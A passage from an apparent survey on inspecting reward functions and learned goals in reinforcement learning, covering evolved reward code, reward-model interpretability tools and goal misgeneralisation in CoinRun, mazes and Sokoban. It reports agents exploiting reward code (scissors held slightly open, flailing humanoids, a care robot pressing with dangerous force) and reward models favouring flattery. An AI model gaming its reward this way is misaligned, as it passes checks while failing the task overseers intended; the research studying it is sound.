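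Over five rounds of revision, the distance between them fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The distance also had almost no correlation with how well the policies scored (−0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simpler movement tasks). An inspector who approves an evolved reward because it resembles a trusted one would therefore be relying on a measure that didn't predict success in these tests. The distance was also measured only in situations that a competent policy visits. Two rewards can match in all of those situations and still differ widely on the behavior of an agent that has found a way to cheat.

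### High scores from strange movements

A robot can score high on a benchmark without doing what people wanted. To check for this, two of the BIRD study's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each completed its task and how natural the movement looked. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. The study was very small, and both raters scored only 24 of the same clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, so they didn't agree closely on what counts as natural.

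The humanoid results are clear enough that this may not matter much. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing as they moved forward.

A control in the study shows that the fault lies in the benchmark's reference reward rather than in the evolved code. The researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Neither had learned from an evolved reward, yet both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies. The reference reward gives credit for an upright posture and forward speed without requiring anything a person would call walking. A search that selects on it can produce flailing robots even if every line of the evolved code is sensible.

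In a second case, it is harder to tell which reward was at fault. A policy meant to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a separate reward that the same benchmark provides for human preferences. The reference reward therefore failed to rule out dangerous force, and the evolved reward evidently failed to prevent it too. The study doesn't include the evolved reward's code. Anyone who had it could quickly read whether it sets an upper limit on force, provided they thought to check.

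Replacing the benchmark score with a judge that watches videos doesn't clearly help. Human raters' completion scores correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks, where contact force is hard to see. On poor policies, a vision-language model's scores were about as close to the benchmark as the human raters' scores were. On the best policies, the model's average error was around 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23.

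### How often agents exploit reward code

Yang and colleagues give the only estimate of how common faulty reward code is. They ran Eureka on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands and sorted the rewards it generated. With 10.4% of them, the agent exploited the reward, scoring highly while failing the task. Another 21.2% gave no useful signal, and both reward and success stayed near zero. For URDP, a later method, the figures were 4.7% and 12.6%.

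One exploited reward was for opening a pair of scissors, and its code included a term for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward. Adding up the reward over a whole episode would have exposed the problem, as with the expert-written reward that kept an agent at the water.

These percentages call for caution because Yang and colleagues don't report how many reward functions they counted or exactly where they drew the line between categories. They also reran a competing method that their paper proposes to replace, using a different language model from the original.

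The estimate also covers the rewards that Eureka generated, including the many it discarded. An agent that exploits its reward and fails the task gets a low fitness score, so selection should remove most of these cases before deployment. The humanoid policies, however, scored well on the measure that was supposed to catch failures, so selecting on that measure would not remove them. This second kind of fault is more worrying for an auditor, and a low rate of the first kind is not evidence that the second is rare.

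### Testing code without training an agent

An inspector can run reward code on its own, feeding it recordings of good and bad behaviour to see which it scores higher. Yang and colleagues did this with a real robot, which people steered through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. Rewards that a language model had written in a single pass, with no selection, ranked a successful attempt above a failed one only 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Rewards from their own method did so 96.5% of the time. The unselected code did little better than guessing even though it contained plausible terms for each task.

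The value of this test depends heavily on the recordings. At one stage, BIRD checked whether each candidate reward gave an expert policy a higher score than a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, although many searches from that stage did no better than the baseline. Almost any reward for opening a drawer will score an expert above a random policy. Recordings of near misses and cheats, such as scissors held slightly open or a car parked on a clear road, make a harder test.

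### Can people predict behaviour from the code?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read reward code and predicted how the trained policy would behave. Claims that such code is interpretable rest on its format, printed examples, and how easy it is to explain a fault once it has been found. The closest human evidence, a study by Booth and colleagues, is discouraging because half of the experts wrote a four-number reward whose best policy was wrong, even though they had chosen every number themselves.

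One experiment indirectly tests whether a language model can judge reward code by reading it. Gao and colleagues have the language model read each reward function and estimate how likely it is to train an expert-level policy, and their search uses the estimate to decide which rewards to develop further. When the BIRD researchers added this feature to a search on four robot-arm tasks, the result was 0.02 below their baseline, with an uncertainty of more than 0.1 either way. If the model could predict which code would work, adding its estimates should have improved the search, though five runs per task could easily miss a small benefit.

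Testing whether readers can predict a policy's behavior from its reward code would take little extra work, since these systems already produce hundreds of reward functions, each with a trained policy. Researchers could show readers the code and ask them to pick the video of the matching policy from several, first with the comments and variable names intact and then with both removed. The difference between the two scores would show how much the comments and names help. The videos should include policies that earn high reward without doing the task properly, because a reader who has understood only the names of the terms will tend to pick a policy that does the task as intended.

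## Inspecting a neural reward model

The reward models in this section learned from data rather than evolving, so findings about them may not apply to evolved rewards. They are still the best-studied test of whether people can interpret a reward function. People train a reward model, a neural network usually far too large to read, when they can't write down what they want. They collect demonstrations or ask someone to compare pairs of behaviours, then fit the network to that data.

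### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues trained their network on the true reward for each step an expert agent took, so the training data contained no human errors. The environment was an 11-by-11-pixel image with a goal square in either the top left or bottom right corner, chosen at random for each episode. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise.

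The network's input was two images, one from before the agent's move and one from after it. The true rule requires both, because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so only the earlier image shows where the goal was. The researchers computed a saliency map, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The output was sensitive almost entirely to the later image, so the network couldn't be applying the true rule. They guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. This rule matches the true one on the training data, because there the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

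A saliency map can suggest a rule like this but can't confirm it. For that, Michaud and colleagues drew images by hand that would never occur in the game:

| Hand-made input | True reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Large and negative |

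The guessed rule predicts the first two results but not the third, which suggests that the network subtracts something when its input includes goals.

The researchers then built a world that always had two goals. In this world, the model's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative the rest of the time, which is quite different from the true reward. But policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the agent the highest output.

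The reward model could fail in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. The model would reward the agent for touching the object, but the agent would receive no true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

In the same study, researchers trained reward models for two Atari games, again on the true reward. To see what these models used, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The ball mattered most in Breakout, where it knocks out bricks, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. Seaquest updates the displayed score when the player earns a point, so the model could predict the reward from whether those pixels had changed. Breakout updates its score display one step too late for this to work.

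Hiding the score had the expected effect on the models' outputs. The Breakout model carried on as before, and the Seaquest model became very noisy. But the returns of policies trained on those outputs don't follow the same pattern:

| Game | Reward used in training | Return, score visible | Return, score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True | 360.3 | 258.5 |
| Breakout | Learned | 141.9 | 90.1 |
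| Seaquest | True | 1,746 | 934 |
| Seaquest | Learned | 712 | 540 |

When agents were trained with the learned rewards, hiding the score reduced the return by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the blur test implied that it would severely harm training in Seaquest and have no effect in Breakout. The return also fell with the true rewards, so either the policies themselves were using the score display or results vary a lot by chance between training runs.

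In both the grid world and Seaquest, inspection showed that the model had learned the wrong rule, which nobody would have noticed from watching the trained agents. But inspection could not show whether the wrong rule mattered. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the tools, which treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by a hundred changes the output greatly but doesn't change the best policy. The agent may behave differently, however, if the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes are swapped, even when that changes the output very little.

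### Potential shaping

Rescaling is the simplest way for two reward functions to look different and still favour the same policies. Potential shaping is a less obvious one. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a chain of states runs from A to B to a goal G, where the episode ends. The original reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. The potentials are 2 for A, 5 for B and 0 for G.

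| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

Walking from A to G beats staying at A by 0.9 under both the shaped and the original reward, even though the individual entries in the shaped table seem to reward going to B and punish reaching the goal. Under the shaped reward, walking returns $2.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -1.1$ and staying at A forever returns $-0.2/(1-0.9) = -2$. Under the original reward, the two returns are 0.9 and 0. An agent at B won't stop there either, because staying forever returns $-5$ and moving on to G returns $-4$.

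This works for any potentials, because along an episode the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state is left, provided the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, and the agent can't choose where it starts. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies however the environment responds to actions. An older theorem they cite shows that any other kind of added term changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

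### Finding the simplest equivalent reward

A confusing reward can be a simple one with shaping added, so it makes sense to try removing the shaping before interpreting the reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this by searching for a potential that makes the resulting reward simpler. One of their measures of simplicity favours rewards that are close to zero on most moves, and another favours rewards that change little from one move to the next. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so it can be applied to any kind of network.

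The search worked well on rewards that had been deliberately disguised. One test used a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal, then added either shaping based on the distance to the goal or random shaping. The result looked like noise, but the search recovered something close to the single goal. It also recovered a more complicated reward for following a particular path.

In the grid world, the method mostly failed on reward models trained on data. A model trained on comparisons between behaviours still looked very noisy afterwards, though the goal stood out a little more. A model trained on demonstrations was even further from the true reward. Results were better on mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects the models' errors, because the method gave a clean result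 when they applied it to a shaped version of the true mountain car reward. If they are right, the noise shows that the model hadn't learned a disguised version of the true reward.

However, which version is simplest depends on how simplicity is measured. In the chain above, potentials of 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for G give both moves towards the goal a reward of 0, while staying at A gives −0.09 and staying at B gives −0.1. The sizes of these four rewards add up to 0.19, against 1 for the original, so this version is simpler by a measure based on average size. But it gives the agent nothing for reaching the goal and a small penalty whenever it stays where it is, and most people would find the original easier to understand. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing the user several simplified versions, which seems wise.

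### What simplifying could remove from an evolved reward

Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but agents learn it at different speeds. In the chain, an untrained agent with the original reward gets no feedback until it reaches G by chance, whereas the shaped reward gives it 2.5 for its first step in the right direction. Jenner and Gleave list this as a limitation of their method. It is a fairly minor one for finding out what a reward model favours.

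The most important part of an evolved reward may be the part that speeds up learning without changing the best policy. Selection compares agents that are still learning, so a reward can spread because it helps them learn faster. Simplifying the reward would then delete the part that was selected, leaving only what any designer would have written. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, for example, changing rewards of −0.01 and 0.99 to the simpler 0 and 1 would remove the small penalty that made the learner explore.

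The search produces a simplified reward and a potential, and an inspector could keep both. The potential shows which states the evolved reward was steering learners towards. Training new agents with and without the potential would show whether it sped up learning. If both groups learned equally fast, drift would be a reasonable explanation for the shaping. No one seems to have tried this on a reward from population-based training.

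### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues also turned the idea of equivalence into a measurement, the EPIC distance, which the BIRD study used on reward code. The first step rewrites each reward in a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Adding shaping to $R$ changes the terms in the brackets by just enough to cancel the shaping. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves and converts it into a distance of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, opposite ones at 1, and uncorrelated ones at about 0.71. A distance of 0.2, typical of the evolved reward code in BIRD, corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

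Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by training on one when the other is the true one, provided that the moves used to measure the distance cover what the trained agents will do. They also designed a reward, "Mirage", to show what happens otherwise. In a maze where the agent has to get around a wall, Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random wandering and 0.00005 on an expert's moves, because neither often visits the spot. On a mixture of the two, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

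Later work found more problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the standard form requires the reward's value on moves unlike any in its training data, where a learned reward is inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of this type is "sound", roughly meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders and still be very close if both contain a large component that doesn't affect the ranking in that environment.

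A more basic limitation is that EPIC needs a reference reward to compare against. People train reward models because they don't have the true reward, so they can't measure a model's distance from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing many learned rewards with each other and trusting the larger clusters more, since different methods produced similar results.

Fitness could serve as the reference for an evolved reward, though closeness to a trusted reward didn't predict success in BIRD. EPIC may be more useful for comparing separate evolutionary runs. Two runs of Capture the Flag could seem to disagree when compared weight by weight, even if one had only moved some reward from picking up the flag to capturing it. EPIC would score them as close if the two reward tables were nearly equivalent.

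### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer could learn about a reward from unlimited data on behaviour or comparisons. They assume the observer knows how these data depend on the reward, including how noisy they are.

| What the observer sees | What remains undetermined |
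|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy that takes better actions more often, with known noise | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons between pieces of behaviour | The scale of the rewards, those of impossible moves, and sometimes everything except their order and which of them are zero |

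In the last two rows, noisy judgments give more information than error-free ones. People make more mistakes when two options are close, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. An error-free judge shows only which option is better.

Shifts between outcomes are the most worrying kind of ambiguity, because they can make a reward fail in a new environment. Suppose a warehouse robot throws a parcel, which lands in a bin half the time and on the floor half the time. One reward pays 1 wherever it lands. Another pays 11 for the bin and −9 for the floor, which also averages 1. Both make throwing exactly as attractive, so no amount of watching the robot would distinguish them. In a building where the throw always misses, the first pays 1 and the second pays −9. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action's consequences differ between the old and the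 new environment, a reward inferred from behaviour could have essentially any value. (The proof applies to rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, and not just on what it does.)

Someone inspecting an evolved reward function has the function itself and can look up the reward it assigns to the floor. The theorem applies instead to anyone who tries to infer the trained agent's goal from its behaviour.

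### Explaining a reward with pairs of trajectories

The hand-made images for the grid world took ingenuity, and a person can draw only so many. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates the idea by generating pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories start from the same moment in an episode, but one follows what the agent did and the other follows something it could have done. The user sees the average reward for each. If driving straight gets +4 and swerving gets +2, the user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

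A search algorithm chooses the pairs by finding alternatives that differ clearly in reward but are otherwise similar to the original. It also favors pairs that are short and realistic, differ from those already shown, and begin where the agent's choice matters. Wehner and colleagues applied it to a reward learned from demonstrations in a grid world where an agent rescues seven people from a burning building.

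They then tested whether the explanations were useful, which is rare in this literature. They trained a separate neural network, as a stand-in for a human reader, on 800 pairs and had it predict the reward for new ones. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real values, so they accounted for at most about a third of the variation. It learned much less from randomly generated pairs. Favoring pairs with a large difference in reward improved its predictions most.

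Predicting new rewards is the right test of an interpretation, but the stand-in network used 46 hand-written features and could process hundreds of examples at once, which people can't. Wehner and colleagues did not test human readers, and they studied only one reward in one environment. They also note that this reward was noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike, so perhaps nobody could have predicted it well from a few hundred examples.

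### Rewards that can't train a new agent

These methods examine a reward without training anything on it. The most direct check is to freeze the reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and see how that agent behaves. Some reward models fail this check badly, even though the agent that trained alongside them behaves well.

Gleave and colleagues saw this in their maze with two reward models learned from demonstrations. The agents that trained alongside the models scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 from training on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished models scored −27.3 and −30.7. Apparently the models gave reasonable rewards for the moves the first agents made, but not for the poor moves an agent makes early in training.

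McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why reward models trained on comparisons can fail to train new agents well. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how much the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from one million to eight million steps in total. More practice improved the first agent, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model performed worse. With eight million steps, nearly all the behaviour in the comparisons was already good, so the model had learned little about how to get from bad running to good. They trained ten reward models for each amount of practice, and five new agents on each model.

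Their second example was a small world with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely left that room, so the reward model had hardly any data about the outer one and sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. New agents found those spots, and almost as many of them did substantially worse than the first agent as did substantially better. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the accidental rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the first, while the first agent's performance barely changed. McKinney and colleagues caution that the environments were simple and that averaging may not work at a larger scale.

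Population-based training creates the same conditions, because the reward and the agent change together and the later agents are all competent. If the evolved reward fails to train an untrained agent, that may be only because its weights suit an agent that can already play, as with the final table in Capture the Flag.

### Reward models for language models

Most recent work concerns the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Such a model is a large language model altered to read a question and an answer and output a single score. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

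Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and there were about 128,000 possible answers for some models and 256,000 for others. One of the smaller models gave "LOVE" 4.56 points, "blacks" −9.25, and "killers" and "massacres" −9.31. The researchers suspect that the low score for "blacks" is a side effect of training models to be harmless, because words for such groups often appear in hateful text. The rankings also varied a lot between models, even those from the same developer, and changed with the wording of the question.

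Some faults are common to many reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of the best and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier attempts to fix them. They also found a bias towards the style of particular language models and a sensitivity to the order of answers. A simple linear correction inside the model reduced some of these problems but not others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses reward models trained under controlled conditions to trace biases to the language model that a reward model started from. This weakens the case for trusting clusters of similar rewards, since models may agree because they share an ancestor. The same problem applies to the 30 Capture the Flag agents.

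Other researchers inspect the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features, each active on only a few inputs. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find features related to safety, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model on such features from the start. There are too many features for people to label, so GPT-4o labels them. For instance, it describes feature 60427 as covering ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Such a label summarises the texts that activate the feature, but someone still has to check how changing the feature affects the score.

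*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports evidence that this check matters. The final score in these models is a weighted sum of the network's last layer of activity, so it can be split exactly into contributions from each of the network's 64 components. Nadaf ranked the components by these contributions, then by the effect of replacing each component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in the other, so a component's contribution was a poor guide to its effect. In one example, the component with the largest contribution (5.60 points) was in the last layer, while the one with the largest effect (30.31 points) was in the first.

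These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, as Nadaf acknowledges. The large effect in the first layer isn't very surprising, because everything later depends on that layer, and replacing its activity is a bit like replacing the text. But the late components that contributed most to the score had almost no effect when Nadaf replaced their activity, which is a reason to doubt that a breakdown of the score explains it.

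He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, apply a similar test to explanations in plain words. Their system reads two answers and names behaviours that may have earned one of them the higher score, such as giving steps in order. A language model then adds the behaviour to the worse answer and removes it from the better one, changing as little else as it can. An explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. The researchers also trained the system on the results of such tests, and measured it on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. These are the results for one of the three reward models they studied:

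| Source of the explanation | Passes both tests | Predicts which answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21.05% | 74.47% |
| GPT-4o | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| Best version of RewardExplainer | 48.44% | 91.56% |

On the other two reward models, the best versions passed 41.43% and 45.32% of the time. So even a system trained for this test gives explanations that fail it more than half the time. Some of the failures may come from the rewriting, which can introduce other changes. The gap between the last two columns shows that an explanation can predict the model's choice nine times out of ten and still name a behaviour that doesn't drive the score, much as "the agent reached the goal" predicted every reward in the grid world's training data.

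He and colleagues used the system to find six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then trained the model on examples where the worse answer had these features. Its score on a benchmark of reward exploits rose from 70.22 to 78.70, but the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.22, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations mattered more on a second benchmark, for biased judgements, where the score rose from 69.04 to 74.54, compared with 70.10 with ordinary data. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the repaired models, so their results don't show whether correcting the rule would change what an agent learns to do. Michaud and colleagues faced the same question in a small grid with two goals.

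## Looking for the goal inside the trained agent

Someone who understood a reward function perfectly could still be wrong about what an agent trained on it will pursue, as with the warehouse robots that followed a yellow line. If two things always occur together in training, rewarding one also rewards the other, and the agent may learn to pursue either.

The learned goal is what the trained policy pursues. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ascribe a goal to an agent only if that helps predict its behaviour. They don't assume that the network represents the goal anywhere. Their best-known example is the video game CoinRun. Another team had already looked inside a network trained to play it, so we can compare what the two approaches found.

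The CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. Each level has a new layout, so the agent can't memorise a route. The agents in both studies learned from designed rewards, without evolution.

### Reading the value function

In 2020, researchers trained a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. It took one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time, had no memory, and output both a policy and a value estimate. Since the coin was the only reward, the value was roughly the agent's estimated chance of completing the level. The agent failed about one level in 200.

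The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered the value. They used attribution, which splits the value into contributions from the activity in an earlier layer. If $a$ is that activity and $F$ is the rest of the network, the contributions are

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In effect, the method turns the layer up from zero and records how much each part adds to the value along the way. The researchers then grouped the contributions into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the images that activated it most.

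The features mostly made sense. Coins usually raised the value, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because of a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network apparently detected as a coin.

The researchers tested two of the labels by editing the network's weights to remove a feature, then running each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

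| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and barely changed the rate of other failures. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them even more often, in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

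This is a real interpretation because it predicted the effect of an edit before anyone made it. But both edits concerned hazards, and the researchers didn't remove the coin feature.

### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still dodged the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it was in the way. They called this an objective robustness failure. It is now usually called goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its reward function rewards.

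The raw score can hide this. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels, the agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, which sounds like an agent that is at least fairly interested in coins. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. (Armstrong and colleagues work on a proprietary method for fixing the problem, which raised the figure to 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate goals.)

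A little variety in the coin's position during training makes agents much more likely to pursue it. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as the share rose. Even 2% seems to have cut these failures to about a third. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere.

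Varied training environments help only if they distinguish the intended goal from other goals often enough to affect training. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent can still learn the wrong goal when training comes close to maximising the average return. The paper proves that this can't happen when training comes close to minimising the worst-case expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return. Existing regret-based methods were more robust in the paper's grid worlds, although they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

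Koch and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate. Using 950 images from different stages of levels, they compared the estimate with and without a coin in view. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that followed that estimate would have stopped there.

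In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin, but the value estimate favoured the wall and the policy went right. In the Capture the Flag agents, the value estimate seemed more likely to reveal a goal than probes for facts about the game. CoinRun is a reason to trust it less, because a value estimate can differ from both the reward it learned to predict and the behaviour of the policy trained alongside it.

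### Would the first inspection have found the second result?

The team that moved the coin also ran the 2020 network in the modified levels. Like the team's own agents, it ran to the end unless it bumped into the coin. So although the network had a feature for coins, and its value estimate rose when one appeared in ordinary levels, it did not go after them.

The main difficulty is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. As researchers pointed out in 2020, a network could give 1 point to the coin and 1 to the wall, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall. It could also give 0 to the coin and 2 to the wall. Training does not favor any of these splits, because they produce different values only when one object appears without the other.

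Attribution can show which distinctions a network uses on ordinary levels, but it can't show that the "coin" feature would respond to a coin elsewhere. When the second team applied the 2020 method to levels with moved coins, no feature picked out coins cleanly. Several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and coins mostly stopped raising the agent's value estimate. This evidence is a bit shaky because the modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game and the team selected a new set of features on them, so the original coin feature could have survived in a weaker form. Koch and colleagues' attribution maps of their own agent suggested that the end wall mattered more than the coin, but didn't settle whether the coin mattered at all.

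The 2020 inspection probably wouldn't have revealed the learned goal by itself, but the editing method could have come close. If the researchers had removed the coin feature and the agent had still completed ordinary levels as often, this would have suggested that the coin wasn't guiding it, without anyone moving a coin. The result would have been less clear if the network had a second way of detecting coins, as it did for buzzsaws. The list of features also suggests which objects to separate in a behavioural test.

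### Editing a goal in a maze

Koch and colleagues trained other agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often still went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters.

Mini and colleagues first collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Even when the walking distance was the same, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, so they describe it as having several goals that depend on the context.

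About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a location they chose.

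This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the representation changed where the agent went. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably had other circuits for finding cheese. The edits also worked less well at steering the agent to places far from the route to the corner.

### Plans in a puzzle game

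The most detailed results so far come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The agents in these studies had no built-in model of the game and no planning algorithm.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate if the agent had to wait a few steps before moving. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route, so they edited its activity to mark the short route as unused and the first square of the long one as part of the plan. Editing the last layer made the agent walk the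 long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't even necessary in a similar network. Individual channels stand for moves in a particular direction, and the network's weights extend these plans step by step:

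1. The network marks short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move to a chosen alternative 86.3% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they had trained independently.

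They then compared the agent's internal evaluation of paths with its reward, which includes a penalty of 0.1 per step. The activity in the path channels doesn't reflect path length. The agent still tends to take short routes, but only because a short path connects box and target first. By exploiting this, the researchers could make it choose the longer of two paths. Someone who knew the reward function would usually have been right to predict a short route, but wrong to attribute it to the step penalty.

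These experiments changed the agent's route but not its destination. An inspector who can read the agent's plan knows what it is about to do, which is useful, but still has to work out why it is going there.

### A search for goals in Craftax

A less successful experiment used Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The agent, a network with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements depend on others, as when making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

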